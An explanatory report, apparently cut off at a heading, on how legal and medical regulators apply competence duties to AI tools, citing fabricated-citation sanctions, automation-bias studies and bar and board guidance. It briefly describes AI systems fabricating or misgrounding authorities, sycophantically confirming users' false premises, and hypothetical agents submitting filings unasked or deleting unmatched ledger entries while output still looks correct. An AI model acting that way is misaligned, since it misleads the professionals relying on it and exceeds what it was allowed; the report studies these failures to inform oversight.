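# Professional Competence Rules That Require Knowing How AI Tools Fail

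## Competence duties and the ways AI tools fail

A duty of competence is the professional obligation to have the knowledge, skill and care that a piece of work needs. Lawyers, doctors, accountants and surveyors all owe one. In the last few years, the bodies that oversee these professions have begun to apply this long-standing duty to artificial intelligence (AI), especially generative AI, which writes text in response to a prompt. Many now expect professionals who use such a tool to have some failure-mode literacy, a working knowledge of how, when and how often the tool goes wrong, and how to notice when it does. It is less clear whether that knowledge protects clients and patients; in 2026, for example, a Delaware lawyer who had plenty of it still submitted invented law to a court.

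The case was a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes. The plaintiffs' lawyers filed a brief on 22 January. Five days later the other side told the court that the brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and made-up legal propositions. The next day the lawyer who had signed it admitted that he had used a generative AI tool to revise the text and had not verified the citations, pointed to a paralegal's review, and filed a corrected version. Vice Chancellor Will (2026) recounted in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* that the correction removed the quotation marks from the erroneous statements but kept the statements. One of them was that Delaware courts recognise that fiduciaries almost always have a personal financial stake aligned with the company they serve. The brief attributed this principle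 to *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a real case about spending corporate funds for personal benefit that does not contain it.

Brinsa reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the lawyer who made this mistake chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, was leading its pilot of the tool, and had completed several courses on AI ethics. He assigned the citation check to a junior attorney and a paralegal and filed without reading the authorities himself. In November the court fined him $2,500 but declined to order more training, which it considered redundant for him.

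### Who sets the duty

A legislature can impose a duty of competence by statute, as US states do in their medical licensing laws. Courts impose one on the people who appear before them, and in most US states the highest court also adopts the conduct rules for lawyers. Regulators such as the UK's General Medical Council set standards for everyone on their register. Membership bodies, common among accountants and surveyors, bind only those who join, though that may be nearly everyone in a field where clients insist on the credential.

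The texts these bodies issue also differ greatly in force. A professional can lose money or a licence just for breaking a binding rule. An ethics opinion, such as the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI, is a body's interpretation of how an existing rule applies to a new situation. It usually has no force of its own, although a disciplinary panel may well follow it. Guidance, which is weaker still, is advice on good practice, but it can later be used as evidence of what a competent practitioner would have done.

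Which of these to use for AI is partly a matter of choice. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a US federal appeals court, said it had considered a rule specifically about AI and asked for public comment. Thirteen judges, professors and practitioners replied, and many thought the rule unnecessary because existing rules already require lawyers to give courts accurate information. The court dropped the proposal and posted a notice on its website reminding lawyers to review their filings. Lawyers in that court have the same binding duty as before, but the notice makes a breach harder to excuse.

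### Knowing and checking

These texts tend to conflate a duty to know, which requires professionals to understand the tool, with a duty to check, which requires them to verify its output however well they understand it.

The Delaware court applied a duty to check. Under its Rule 11, a signature on a filing certifies that the signer has made a reasonable inquiry and that the law in it is real. Will wrote that lawyers may use generative AI if they carefully verify what it produces, and that they cannot delegate this obligation to a paralegal, much less to a program. This duty does not depend on how well the lawyer understands language models. Another court came closer to a duty to know. Data Privacy and Security Insider reports that it treated a lawyer's unawareness of the risk of invented cases as an aggravating fact, given how many lawyers had already been punished for the same thing.

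A regulator has reasons to want both a duty to check a tool's output and a duty to know how the tool fails. A duty to check covers failures that nobody has described yet, and an investigator can find out afterwards whether the professional complied. But people who don't know how a tool fails will often check the wrong thing. A paralegal who thinks the danger is fake cases will confirm that *Perconti* exists and check nothing else about it. Some failures also leave nothing to verify, as when a doctor's software doesn't raise an alarm it should have. Knowing how a tool fails also helps the professional decide beforehand whether it suits the job and where to spend the limited time available for checking. A duty to know isn't enough on its own, though, because the Delaware lawyer would probably have satisfied it.

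### How the tools go wrong

The best-known failure is hallucination, plausible output with no basis in fact. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street firm, told a New York bankruptcy judge that an emergency motion it had filed contained fabricated citations and misquoted authorities. Canadian Lawyer's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* notes that the firm's internal review had missed the errors. An opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, caught them. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* reports that Boies Schiller had itself apologised to a different judge earlier that year for missing a co-counsel's AI errors. Fabrications are hard to spot partly because they read like accurate output. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points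 out that language models present both in the same fluent and often confident prose.

A misgrounded citation, such as the one to *Perconti* in the Delaware brief, cites a real source for something it does not say. It is harder to catch than an invented case because looking up the case shows only that it exists, and finding the error requires reading the decision.

Omissions are even harder to notice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI in diagnosis, describes a commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors could eventually recognize a false alert, but the model gave them no sign of the patients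 it missed.

Output can also be out of date or biased. An accountant who asks a chatbot for a tax threshold may get last year's figure if the model's developer collected the training data before the threshold changed. Bias can come from what the developers chose to predict. Sánchez recounts an audit of software that picked out patients for extra care, using past health spending as a stand-in for illness. Hospitals spend less on Black patients than on others who are equally ill, so the software missed many of them, and no user could have seen this from one patient's score. In the auditors' simulation, switching to a direct measure of illness raised the share of Black patients among those flagged from 17.7% to 46.5%.

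Language models also tend to agree with the person using them, which is called sycophancy. A surveyor who asks why a crack in a wall proves subsidence may get a well-organised account of subsidence, even when the real cause is shrinking plaster. The surveyor supplied the mistake, but the model's agreement makes it look independently confirmed. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that such agreement discourages people from evaluating the answer critically.

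AI agents, systems that plan and carry out many steps on their own, can also fail by taking a wrong action. An agent told to prepare a client's tax return might submit it too, or might reconcile the books by deleting an entry it could not match. Every number in the final report may still look right. An accountant who reads the output afterward is too late to prevent the submission and may not notice the deletion, so the user has to know beforehand what the agent can do and which steps need a person's approval.

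### Automation bias and the mammogram study

All of these failures cause harm when a person accepts them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues clearly demonstrated it among radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast-imaging findings. Each image came with a suggested category that appeared to come from an AI system. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave readers reason to trust them, but wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

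| Readers | Number | Average time reading mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | about 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Of the 12 misleading cases, the average beginner got between two and three right and the average veteran between five and six. Confidence seems to have mattered. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* reports that beginners rated the system's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own skill at two.

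The same figures illustrate two opposite errors. Over-reliance is the share of wrong outputs that readers accept, and under-reliance is the share of right outputs that they reject. Under-reliance, counted whenever a reader gave a wrong category despite a right suggestion, was about 20% for beginners and 18% for veterans. Over-reliance was at most 80% for beginners and 55% for veterans. These are upper limits because some of the wrong ratings may have been the readers' own mistakes rather than copies of the machine's. Veterans showed much less over-reliance than beginners, but nearly the same under-reliance.

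These numbers should not be applied to hospitals. The AI was simulated, the ratings had no consequences for any patient, and, as Sánchez notes, an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use. Only five veterans took part. The readers did no unaided round, so the gap between the last two columns combines the harm of bad suggestions with the help of good ones, and the two effects can't be separated. The results still show the direction of the overall effect, and that it occurred in people with a decade of practice. In another experiment Sánchez covers, the same wrong advice impaired doctors' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or from a human expert.

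An AI tool can also mislead by failing to flag something. Sánchez describes ten readers from the UK's breast-screening service who examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The study was small and used a deliberately difficult set of images, but it suggests that people take a missing prompt as a sign that nothing is wrong.

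If regulators address only over-reliance, professionals may learn to distrust AI tools even when the tools are right. In a trial of 50 doctors that Sánchez reviews, those with access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored 76% on written diagnostic cases, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. One explanation the investigators offered but did not test is that doctors dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. A doctor may be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for disregarding a right one.

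The aim is appropriate reliance, which Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe as telling correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to it. Someone who accepts everything from a tool that is right 95% of the time will be right just as often but will catch none of its errors, which amounts to no under-reliance and 100% over-reliance.

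### From a known failure to a corrected one

Knowing how an AI tool fails prevents a given error only if five things happen in order: someone discovers the failure, someone teaches it to the tool's users, and the user remembers the lesson, recognises the failure in a live case, and acts. Suppose, for illustration, that each step succeeds 90% of the time when the earlier ones have. All five would then succeed about 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so a modest failure rate at each step produces a large one overall.

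The first step came late with the sepsis model because a doctor who sees alerts one patient at a time cannot calculate its miss rate. It was taken long ago for invented citations. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* points to hundreds of court decisions that touch on the problem.

Teaching is the usual remedy because it is the step that institutions control most directly. A federal judge in Connecticut ordered a lawyer to take three hours of courses on responsible AI use and to share publicly what he had learned, according to Law360's *Conn. Atty Sanctioned For Another Case Of AI Misuse*. Instruction is thin in some places. Neals, a federal judge, explained in a letter that an intern had used ChatGPT to research one of his decisions, against a chambers policy that he had until then communicated only by word of mouth. Sullivan & Cromwell, by contrast, required its lawyers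 to complete two training modules before getting access to generative AI, and tracked completion. The modules covered fabricated citations, misread authorities and inaccurate quotations, and included the instruction to "trust nothing and verify everything", according to the firm's letter, which Law360 quotes.

The false citations still went out in an emergency motion, where deadline pressure makes it easy to overlook a half-remembered training module. Recognizing an error is probably harder than remembering the training. An instruction to verify everything does not identify which sentence is wrong, and the wrong sentence reads just like the ones around it.

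In Delaware, opposing counsel recognised the errors and by 27 January had told the lawyer where his brief misstated the law. He still had to compare the cited decisions with what he had written, and by the next day he had deleted the quotation marks.

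## What bar rules ask lawyers to know

The Delaware court fined the lawyer for what he failed to check, but codes of professional conduct set out what lawyers have to know. The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national body, publishes a model code on which most states base their own rules. Model Rule 1.1 requires a lawyer to have the legal knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that the work reasonably needs. Technology appears only in Comment 8, a note to the rule, under which lawyers should keep up with the benefits and risks of the technology relevant to their practice. Comments guide interpretation of the rules but add no duties. A lawyer who knows nothing about AI therefore breaks Rule 1.1 only if their work is incompetent.

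### Formal Opinion 512

In July 2024 the ABA's ethics committee applied this rule to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what the specific tool can and cannot do, though they need not become experts, so a general awareness that AI makes things up is not enough.

AI tools fail in quite different ways. Conley (2025) explains in *Understanding the Duty of Competence for Attorneys Using Generative AI* that a free chatbot and a legal research product are completely different tools. A chatbot working only from its training predicts likely text, so it may produce a plausible name for a case that doesn't exist. Research products such as Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software first searches a database of real legal documents and the model then writes an answer from the results.

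A lawyer can gain the necessary understanding personally or consult someone who has it. A large firm can ask its librarians or technology staff, but a sole practitioner may have nobody to ask except the vendor, who wants to sell the product. Consulting someone else also means that the person who understands the tool is not the person who decides whether to rely on its output. An IT department may know that a product handles recent court decisions badly, while the litigator using it under deadline may not know.

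Lawyers also have to keep this understanding current. The committee set no interval for updating it, and a vendor can replace the model inside a product without changing anything the user sees.

The committee wrote that the tools can invent authorities, and that their output may be unreliable, incomplete or discriminatory if the data behind them is limited, outdated or biased. It also wrote that the tools cannot understand the meaning of the text they generate. A lawyer can guard against the failures it listed whether or not that explanation fits current models. Conley adds two failures from a 2024 study of language models by Dahl and colleagues. The models often accepted a false legal premise in a question instead of correcting it, a form of sycophancy, and they overestimated how likely their answers were to be right.

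Under the opinion, how much of a tool's output a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. She remains fully responsible for the work however much she reviews, and she may not leave a tool alone to advise clients, negotiate their claims or do anything else that needs her personal judgement. Within those limits, she may check a tool less if she has good reason to trust it. She therefore needs to understand the tool to decide how much to check, and if she overestimates its reliability, she will check too little.

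### Less checking for legal tools

The opinion is weakest where it identifies tools that may need less checking. Under the opinion, lighter review may be enough if the lawyer has already tested the tool's accuracy, as in the committee's example involving a large set of contracts, or if the tool is designed for legal work. Conley reads the second exception as covering a legal tool used for a discrete task such as generating ideas, but a less careful reader could easily think it covers legal research.

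A footnote in the same opinion cites a Stanford study that should discourage the broader reading. Magesh and colleagues tested legal research tools from the major publishers, releasing their results in 2024 and publishing them in a journal in 2025. The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. The study counted both invented and misgrounded answers as hallucinations, a broader definition than this report uses.

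The committee did have some reason to treat legal tools differently. When Dahl and colleagues asked general-purpose models direct questions about randomly selected federal cases, the models hallucinated between 58% (ChatGPT 4) and 88% (Llama 2) of the time. The two studies asked different questions, so the gap between their results only roughly indicates how much retrieval helped. Models have improved greatly since 2024, so a lawyer choosing a tool in late 2026 can't infer the tool's error rate from either study.

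The kinds of error will probably change less than the error rates. Retrieval makes invented cases less likely because it gives the model real documents, but the model can still cite a real document for the wrong proposition. Conley gives the example of an answer that correctly states that Americans have a right to same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, the decision on police interrogation. A legal research tool may therefore make fewer errors than a chatbot but still require more time to check each citation, because somebody has to read the decision.

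A lawyer's own testing is a better basis for trust, but it requires more questions than most people would guess. Suppose a tool gets 17% of questions wrong, and a lawyer tries it on ten questions whose answers she already knows. She will see no errors about 16% of the time (0.83¹⁰). To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 17%, she needs 17 correct answers in a row. To be as confident that it is below 5%, she needs 59. These figures assume that errors occur independently and that her test questions resemble her real ones.

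A test is better evidence of a tool's reliability than ordinary use, because in a test the lawyer knows the right answers. In daily use she counts every error she misses as a success, so she trusts a tool too much when its mistakes are hard to spot. Conley cites a related worry that lawyers will check less diligently once most AI citations are reliable, and will then miss the few that aren't. Conley herself advises caution with new legal tools.

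The allowance makes more sense when it depends on the task. A lawyer who asks for ten possible arguments loses little if three are worthless, because she will research the others before using them. A wrong citation in a brief gets no such later check, and it does the same damage whichever company's product supplied it.

### California

California has gone further than the ABA in separating the duty to know from the duty to check. Its state bar first issued guidance on generative AI in November 2023. In August 2025 the California Supreme Court (2025) directed the bar to consider adding the guidance's principles to the comments on the conduct rules, and whether lawyers needed more guidance on AI agents. The bar's trustees approved a new version of the guidance on 14 May 2026, according to the State Bar of California's *Ethics & Technology Resources*.

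Under the State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), competence requires a lawyer to reasonably understand a system's capabilities, data sources, limitations, and material risks and benefits before using it, and then to review, verify and correct its output with her own professional judgement. The bar adds that competence with agents includes understanding "common failure modes", which comes close to explicitly requiring lawyers to know how AI tools fail. It warns that output may be false, misleading, fabricated, incomplete or biased, but does not indicate how often any of these problems occurs or in what kind of work. It also expects lawyers to reassess a system periodically, including when they use it for something new.

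Before using an agent, a lawyer also has to understand how much autonomy it has, when it may act without a prompt, what data it can reach and what safeguards would prevent errors. An agent connected to a firm's email and document system might carry one client's information into another client's matter. The bar therefore expects lawyers to limit such access and forbids them to let an agent file documents or communicate with a court on its own.

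All of this is guidance. In March 2026, the bar's ethics committee also began proposing changes to the text accompanying the binding rules. LawSites' *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026) described the package as the first to write specific AI obligations into California's rules, but Dent's *New guidance, proposed rule changes on generative AI in legal practice* (2026) points out that the proposals alter only the comments.

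The committee revised the package in June after a first round of public comment. The new comment on competence in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls for professional judgement about all aspects of a lawyer's use of technology, including inputs and outputs. It explicitly calls for verification only of legal authorities, including those a lawyer cites to a client or another party. A separate comment on candour to courts covers authorities that are fabricated, misstated or taken out of context, so it would apply to a misgrounded citation like the one to *Perconti*. The second round of public comment closed on 6 August 2026, and the changes can take effect only if the state's supreme court approves them.

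The legislature moved faster, and Governor Newsom signed Senate Bill 574 on 30 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), requires lawyers who use generative AI to take reasonable steps to verify its output and correct any errors. They must also disclose their use of AI to the court in all documents they submit. A separate provision bars court filings from containing any citation that a lawyer responsible for the filing has not personally verified, so the Delaware lawyer's reliance on a paralegal would not satisfy it.

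An earlier draft of SB 574 would have required the lawyer to have "personally read and verified" each citation, but legislators struck out "read and" before passing the bill, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances*. A lawyer could now argue that she verified a misgrounded citation by confirming that it exists. The law firm Holland & Knight takes a stricter view of the duty to verify AI output. It says reasonable verification may require confirming that an authority exists, remains good law and supports the proposition (Carolino, 2026, *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use*). The firm also notes that the personal duty covers every citation in a filing, including one from an associate or an old brief.

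| California text | Force | What the lawyer must understand | What the lawyer must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical Guidance, May 2026 | Advice | The system's capabilities, data sources, limits and risks; for agents, also their autonomy and common failure modes | All output she uses |
| Proposed comments, June 2026 version | Would guide the reading of binding rules | No new list; professional judgement about inputs and outputs | That cited authorities exist and are accurate; in court, also that none is misstated or out of context |
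| Senate Bill 574 | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Nothing specific; the general duty of competence remains | Output, by reasonable steps; every citation in a court filing, personally |

In California, the most detailed account of what a lawyer must know is the least binding, and the statute is almost entirely about checking. A duty to check is easier to enforce than a duty to understand, because people can dispute what counts as a reasonable understanding of the system.

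### Other states

Some states allow less discretion over checking than the ABA does. In the passages that Conley quotes, Florida's Opinion 24-1 (January 2024) requires lawyers to verify the accuracy and sufficiency of all research that generative AI performs. A notice from New Jersey's courts that month extended this to all information that AI generates. The Pennsylvania and Philadelphia bars specify all citations "and the materials cited", which is useful because it sends the lawyer to the decision itself. None of these passages makes an exception for tools that the lawyer has tested or that a legal publisher sells.

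Jurisdictions also differ on what a lawyer must understand about a tool. Pennsylvania and Kentucky expect a lawyer to understand how the technology works. The D.C. Bar asks for somewhat less, a reasonable and current understanding of how to use it with due regard for its dangers and limitations. Texas gives the clearest reason for the duty, which is that a lawyer without a reasonable and current understanding of the technology cannot evaluate the risk of wrong answers or of exposing a client's confidences.

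The D.C. version seems closer to what a lawyer needs. A lawyer who has learned that a language model predicts the next word knows why it might invent a case, but she would still need to find out whether her research product misses unpublished decisions, or how it responds to a question with a mistake in it. She can learn these facts about the product's behaviour without any theory of language models.

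Kentucky's bar also wrote that, as the technology develops, a lawyer who does not use an available AI tool may fail in her duty of competence. The ABA committee similarly expected AI to become common enough to change what clients can expect of a competent lawyer. A lawyer who learns only how the tools fail may avoid them, and under these opinions she may one day have to justify that choice too.

Florida is considering outright bans on using AI agents for certain legal tasks. Robert (2026) reports in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* that, under a proposed advisory opinion, agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do other work that calls for a lawyer's own judgement. A bar committee is due to vote on it in December 2026, with a final vote likely in the spring. A lawyer who may not use an agent to negotiate doesn't need to know how often it would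 give away too much, but she does need to know how agents fail at the tasks that are still allowed. The drafters' example is an agent that manages a lawyer's calendar by assigning other agents to read her email, record and transcribe meetings, notify the people invited and propose agendas. Each task carries its own risks, and a lawyer who thinks of the system as a calendar tool will probably not look for them.

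In 2024 a task force of the New York State Bar Association found that the existing conduct rules gave helpful guidance on AI and that lawyers and judges mainly needed more education. But on 31 October 2026 the association's governing body approved the 96-page *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which has separate guidelines on competence, on bias and reliability, on verification and on agents. The association is voluntary, so its guidelines do not bind New York's lawyers as the courts' own rules do.

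### Whether the existing duties are enough

Conley argues that the guidance from the ABA and the states amounts to a principle of informed decision-making. A lawyer must know enough about a particular tool and a particular task to decide that using the tool for that task is in the client's best interest. A tool good enough to put the events of a case in order may be a poor choice for estimating what the case is worth, so the lawyer has to decide again when the task changes.

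Lawyers must also verify AI output, which in Conley's account means checking for far more than invented cases. They have to look for inaccurate, incomplete and misgrounded answers and consider whether the reasoning is sound. To do this, a lawyer must keep what Conley calls cognitive agency, the capacity to do the legal reasoning herself. Conley worries that a lawyer who relies on AI for long enough may lose the ability to question its work. Telling her to check more carefully would then do little good.

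Conley acknowledges that this principle faces a difficulty because nobody can fully explain how a language model arrives at an answer. The California bar conceded in 2023 that even a tool's developers can't. "Informed" can then only mean informed about how the tool behaves: what it gets wrong, how often, and on which questions. Error rates are the hardest of these to learn. Vendors are in the best position to measure them, but Conley finds that their tools come with disclaimers and warnings instead of explanations. She concludes that a vendor's silence will not excuse the lawyer. That may well be the law, but it leaves many lawyers to make an informed decision without the error rate, the number that matters most to that decision.

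Others have held that no new rules are needed. When California's ethics committee recommended the first guidance in November 2023, it told the State Bar that the existing rules were "robust" and covered the issues generative AI then raised. The Fifth Circuit took a similar view when it dropped its proposed AI rule in June 2024. That rule would have required lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had reviewed its citations and legal analysis for accuracy.

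One advantage of this position is that a general duty of competence applies to a new kind of tool as soon as it appears, while a rule written for chatbots in 2023 might not have covered agents. A general duty also spares lawyers from tracking a different requirement in every courtroom. Conley quotes Browning, a former judge, who called individual judges' standing orders on AI a "mosaic of inconsistent, individual rulings".

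The defenders of the existing rules are largely right about citations in court filings. The Delaware judge needed no new rule to find a violation. But a rule that can punish an error may do little to prevent it. Conley cites Gunder, a law professor, who attributes the early cases of invented citations to lawyers not knowing how generative AI works or that it tends to hallucinate. That explanation was more persuasive in 2023 than it is now, after several years of widely reported sanctions, and it doesn't fit the Delaware lawyer at all.

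The case for new text is stronger where no judge or opponent will examine the work. Conley points out that Rule 11 can catch a brief full of invented cases but is unlikely to catch a lawyer who missed a good argument because her tool left it out. Rule 11 doesn't apply to a memo for a client or an email sent by an AI agent. California's proposed comment on competence would help with the memo by requiring lawyers to verify the authorities they cite to clients. The general rule is sound, but it gives a lawyer who uses agents very little to act on. The California guidance at least identifies what she should find out before switching one on.

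In 2026 the California committee stated that the current rules already dictate how lawyers may use AI, but it also proposed amendments, which it called clarifying. Pressure for a national approach is growing too. According to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*, a New York City Bar Association committee wants the ABA's Model Rules to include a framework for AI.

### One brief

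Suppose a lawyer in Sacramento in February 2027 represents an employer that wants to enforce a clause stopping a former salesman from working for a competitor. California law voids almost all such clauses. She plans to use a legal research tool and must file a brief in state court.

Before using an AI research tool, a lawyer needs to know which courts and dates its database covers and whether it recognises decisions that later courts have overruled. Formal Opinion 512 lets her rely on other people's expertise, so she can ask her firm's librarian, but she should ask again if the vendor has updated the product. She has to find out who can see what she types, because Senate Bill 574 bars her from entering confidential information into a system open to people she hasn't authorised. She also needs to know whether the product can send or file documents. If it can, she must make sure nothing reaches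 the court without her approval.

While she works, she most needs to know how the tool responds to her own assumptions. If she asks for cases showing why a two-year ban is enforceable, the tool may return decisions from states that allow such bans. If she asks whether California courts enforce them, she is more likely to learn that her client has a problem. She should give no weight to how confident the answer sounds. She can use its list of possible arguments fairly freely if she researches each one before adding it to the draft.

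Afterwards, she must check every citation, including those she copied from last year's brief. She should confirm that each case exists, is still good law and supports her sentence. The statute may not strictly require her to read each decision, but she has no other dependable way to confirm that it supports what she wrote. She then corrects any errors and discloses to the court that she used generative AI.

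A lawyer could verify every citation in an AI-drafted brief and still miss the most important case against her, because if the tool never returned that case, no citation in the draft will lead her to it. The candour rule wouldn't help, because it obliges her to disclose adverse authority only if she knows of it. She has to run a separate search to find the case, and she has little reason to do so unless she knows that the tool can leave out relevant cases.

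## What medical regulators ask doctors to know

Many doctors now use an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Bradfield and Mahar (2025), in *Is AI A OK*, describe it as a language model that predicts text to generate complex records quickly. The note may leave out something the patient said even if every sentence in it is true. A lawyer who suspects that a research tool left out a case can search for it elsewhere, but a doctor often has only the memory of the people in the room, unless the clinic kept a recording or transcript. The omission may do harm weeks later, when a different doctor relies on the note.

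The hospital or clinic often chooses the software, so a doctor may have to use a product whose contract and test results she has never seen. She can look up official information about some products because regulators treat them as medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears a device for a stated use. A lawyer at the national federation of medical boards, giving personal views, warned in *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (2026) that this use is usually narrower than the sales material implies. The lawyer advised boards to ask for the clearance letter and for performance figures broken down by the kinds of patient they serve.

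Scribes mostly fall outside this system. According to the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Safety Scenario* (2025), Australia's device regulator generally does not regulate them, and they lack rigorous evidence on safety and performance. Researchers have also paid them little attention. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies and found 88 on diagnosis but only 11 on administrative and documentation tools. Four of those 11 measured the quality of the output. A doctor can therefore probably learn more about software that reads X-rays than about scribes.

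### The American boards

The boards that license American doctors belong to the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB). The FSMB issues its policies as guidance to encourage consistency among the boards, and it cannot discipline anyone. In its main text on AI, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), the FSMB says doctors should know a tool's design, training data and outputs well enough to assess its reliability and to identify and reduce bias.

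That is a demanding standard, and it requires knowledge of the particular tool. Many doctors will be unable to meet it, because developers do not reliably publish what data they trained a product on. The FSMB itself wants standards that would require them to disclose this. As with legal tools, a record of how the product behaves, such as a count of an AI scribe's omissions, would help a doctor more than information about its design or training data.

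The FSMB's policy has no test of understanding, but a doctor must be able to explain what she did with the tool's advice in a given case. If she follows a recommendation, she should be prepared to give her reasons, and following it without any may fall below the standard of care even when the patient does well. If she rejects it, she should document why, and her reason should generally be that following it would not uphold the standard of care. This limit on reasons for disagreeing could lead doctors to rely too much on the tool, because two treatments are often both acceptable, and a doctor who prefers the one the software didn't recommend has fewer reasons she can give.

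The FSMB expects a doctor to offer a reasonable interpretation of how an AI tool reached its output, even when the tool is too complex for anyone to explain step by step. It is hard to see how a board would decide whether that interpretation is reasonable, since it can't compare it with the software's actual workings. But it can still judge the doctor's separate explanation of why the treatment suited the patient.

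The FSMB wants doctors to take accredited courses regularly. It also wants the hospitals, insurers and others who select decision-support tools to educate doctors about them, share performance reports and review each tool's efficacy. A doctor would learn much more about a tool's failures from a performance report than from a general course on AI. But state boards regulate doctors, as the policy acknowledges. They generally can't make a hospital share its reports with doctors, even though they can discipline a doctor who misunderstood the software.

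New Mexico has attached penalties to a duty of this kind. The New Mexico Medical Board's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2024) required doctors to have basic AI literacy, regardless of who had introduced the tool. They had to be able to explain the tool's capabilities and limitations, assess the quality of its output and guard against bias. The policy also repeated the FSMB's language on design and training data, which the board dropped when it revised the policy in August 2025. Under the revision, doctors should demonstrate a basic understanding of AI technologies and be aware of AI's limitations and biases. The board also warns that failure to properly understand or oversee AI could constitute unprofessional or dishonourable conduct, with possible penalties from a letter of concern to loss of the licence.

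So the board lowered the standard of knowledge and stated the consequences of failing to meet it. The new standard is probably easier to apply, because a disciplinary panel can more easily decide whether a doctor understood that AI scribes make mistakes than whether she knew enough about one scribe's training data. But the board did not explain how a doctor would demonstrate a basic understanding, and it encourages but does not require continuing education on the subject.

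Most boards have done much less. *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* reports a review of public minutes from 63 boards, which found that 24 had put AI on the agenda since 2023 and most had not moved beyond awareness. In May 2026 the FSMB set up a group to draft recommendations or model guidelines for the boards. The group will focus on tools that perform clinical functions with little or no supervision by a doctor, according to the FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026). Its report is due in April 2027.

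An AI system called Doctronic is already renewing existing prescriptions in Utah. The state's AI office, which is separate from its medical board, authorised the system, with doctors reviewing the renewals in the first phase. The board asked the state to suspend the arrangement, and the state declined. A rule about what doctors must know does little for patients if no doctor reviews their prescriptions.

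### Britain and Australia

*Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies*, from the UK's General Medical Council (GMC), applies the regulator's existing binding standards to the new tools. The GMC has no list of what doctors must know about AI. The extracts in the GMC's *Annex* require doctors to be competent in all aspects of their work, to recognise and work within the limits of their competence, and to keep up to date with developments that affect their work. The GMC's only statement on training is that doctors will likely have to take part in some as AI spreads, and it does not name a provider.

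The GMC is more realistic about who chooses the software than New Mexico's 2024 policy is. It recognises that many doctors have no part in developing, buying or updating it, and expects those who created, tested or updated a tool to remain responsible for that work. A doctor who only uses the tool is responsible for the decisions she makes with it. She should also discuss its uncertainties and limitations with patients, which indirectly requires her to learn them.

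Researchers commissioned by the GMC interviewed doctors who had used AI in the previous 12 months. The GMC's *Doctors using AI share thoughts on its growing use in medicine* reports that the doctors recognised the risks and felt confident managing them. The beginners in the mammogram experiment were unsure of themselves and deferred to the machine, so confidence may help. But interviews can't show whether these doctors would notice a wrong output, and nothing in the GMC's advice would either.

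The GMC's resource does not mention AI scribes. Medical Protection, an organisation that supports doctors facing claims and complaints, argued in *AI scribe tools are missing essential non-verbal cues* that regulatory guidance needs to improve. The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* (2026) explicitly covers scribes and AI built into devices. British rules may also become more detailed. In October 2026 the government accepted all 44 recommendations of a doctor-led commission on regulating AI in healthcare, according to Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026).

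Australia's national regulator, Ahpra, is more specific about what doctors should know. Under its *Meeting your professional obligations when using Artificial Intelligence in healthcare*, a practitioner should at a minimum review a tool's product information, including how the developer trained it and tested it on different populations, its intended use, its limitations, and the clinical contexts where she should not use it. This is the most practical of the regulators' knowledge duties because it directs the doctor to a document she can read. Its usefulness depends on the document, however, and for an AI scribe that no device regulator has examined, the vendor largely decides what to include.

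Ahpra also expects the user or her organisation to test every tool before clinical use, even if the device regulator has approved it. A sole practitioner would have to do this herself, but in a hospital, the practitioner and the hospital could each assume that the other had done it. The guidance interprets existing codes of conduct and creates no new offence. It does not require practitioners to take a particular course or prove their understanding.

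### What hospitals should teach

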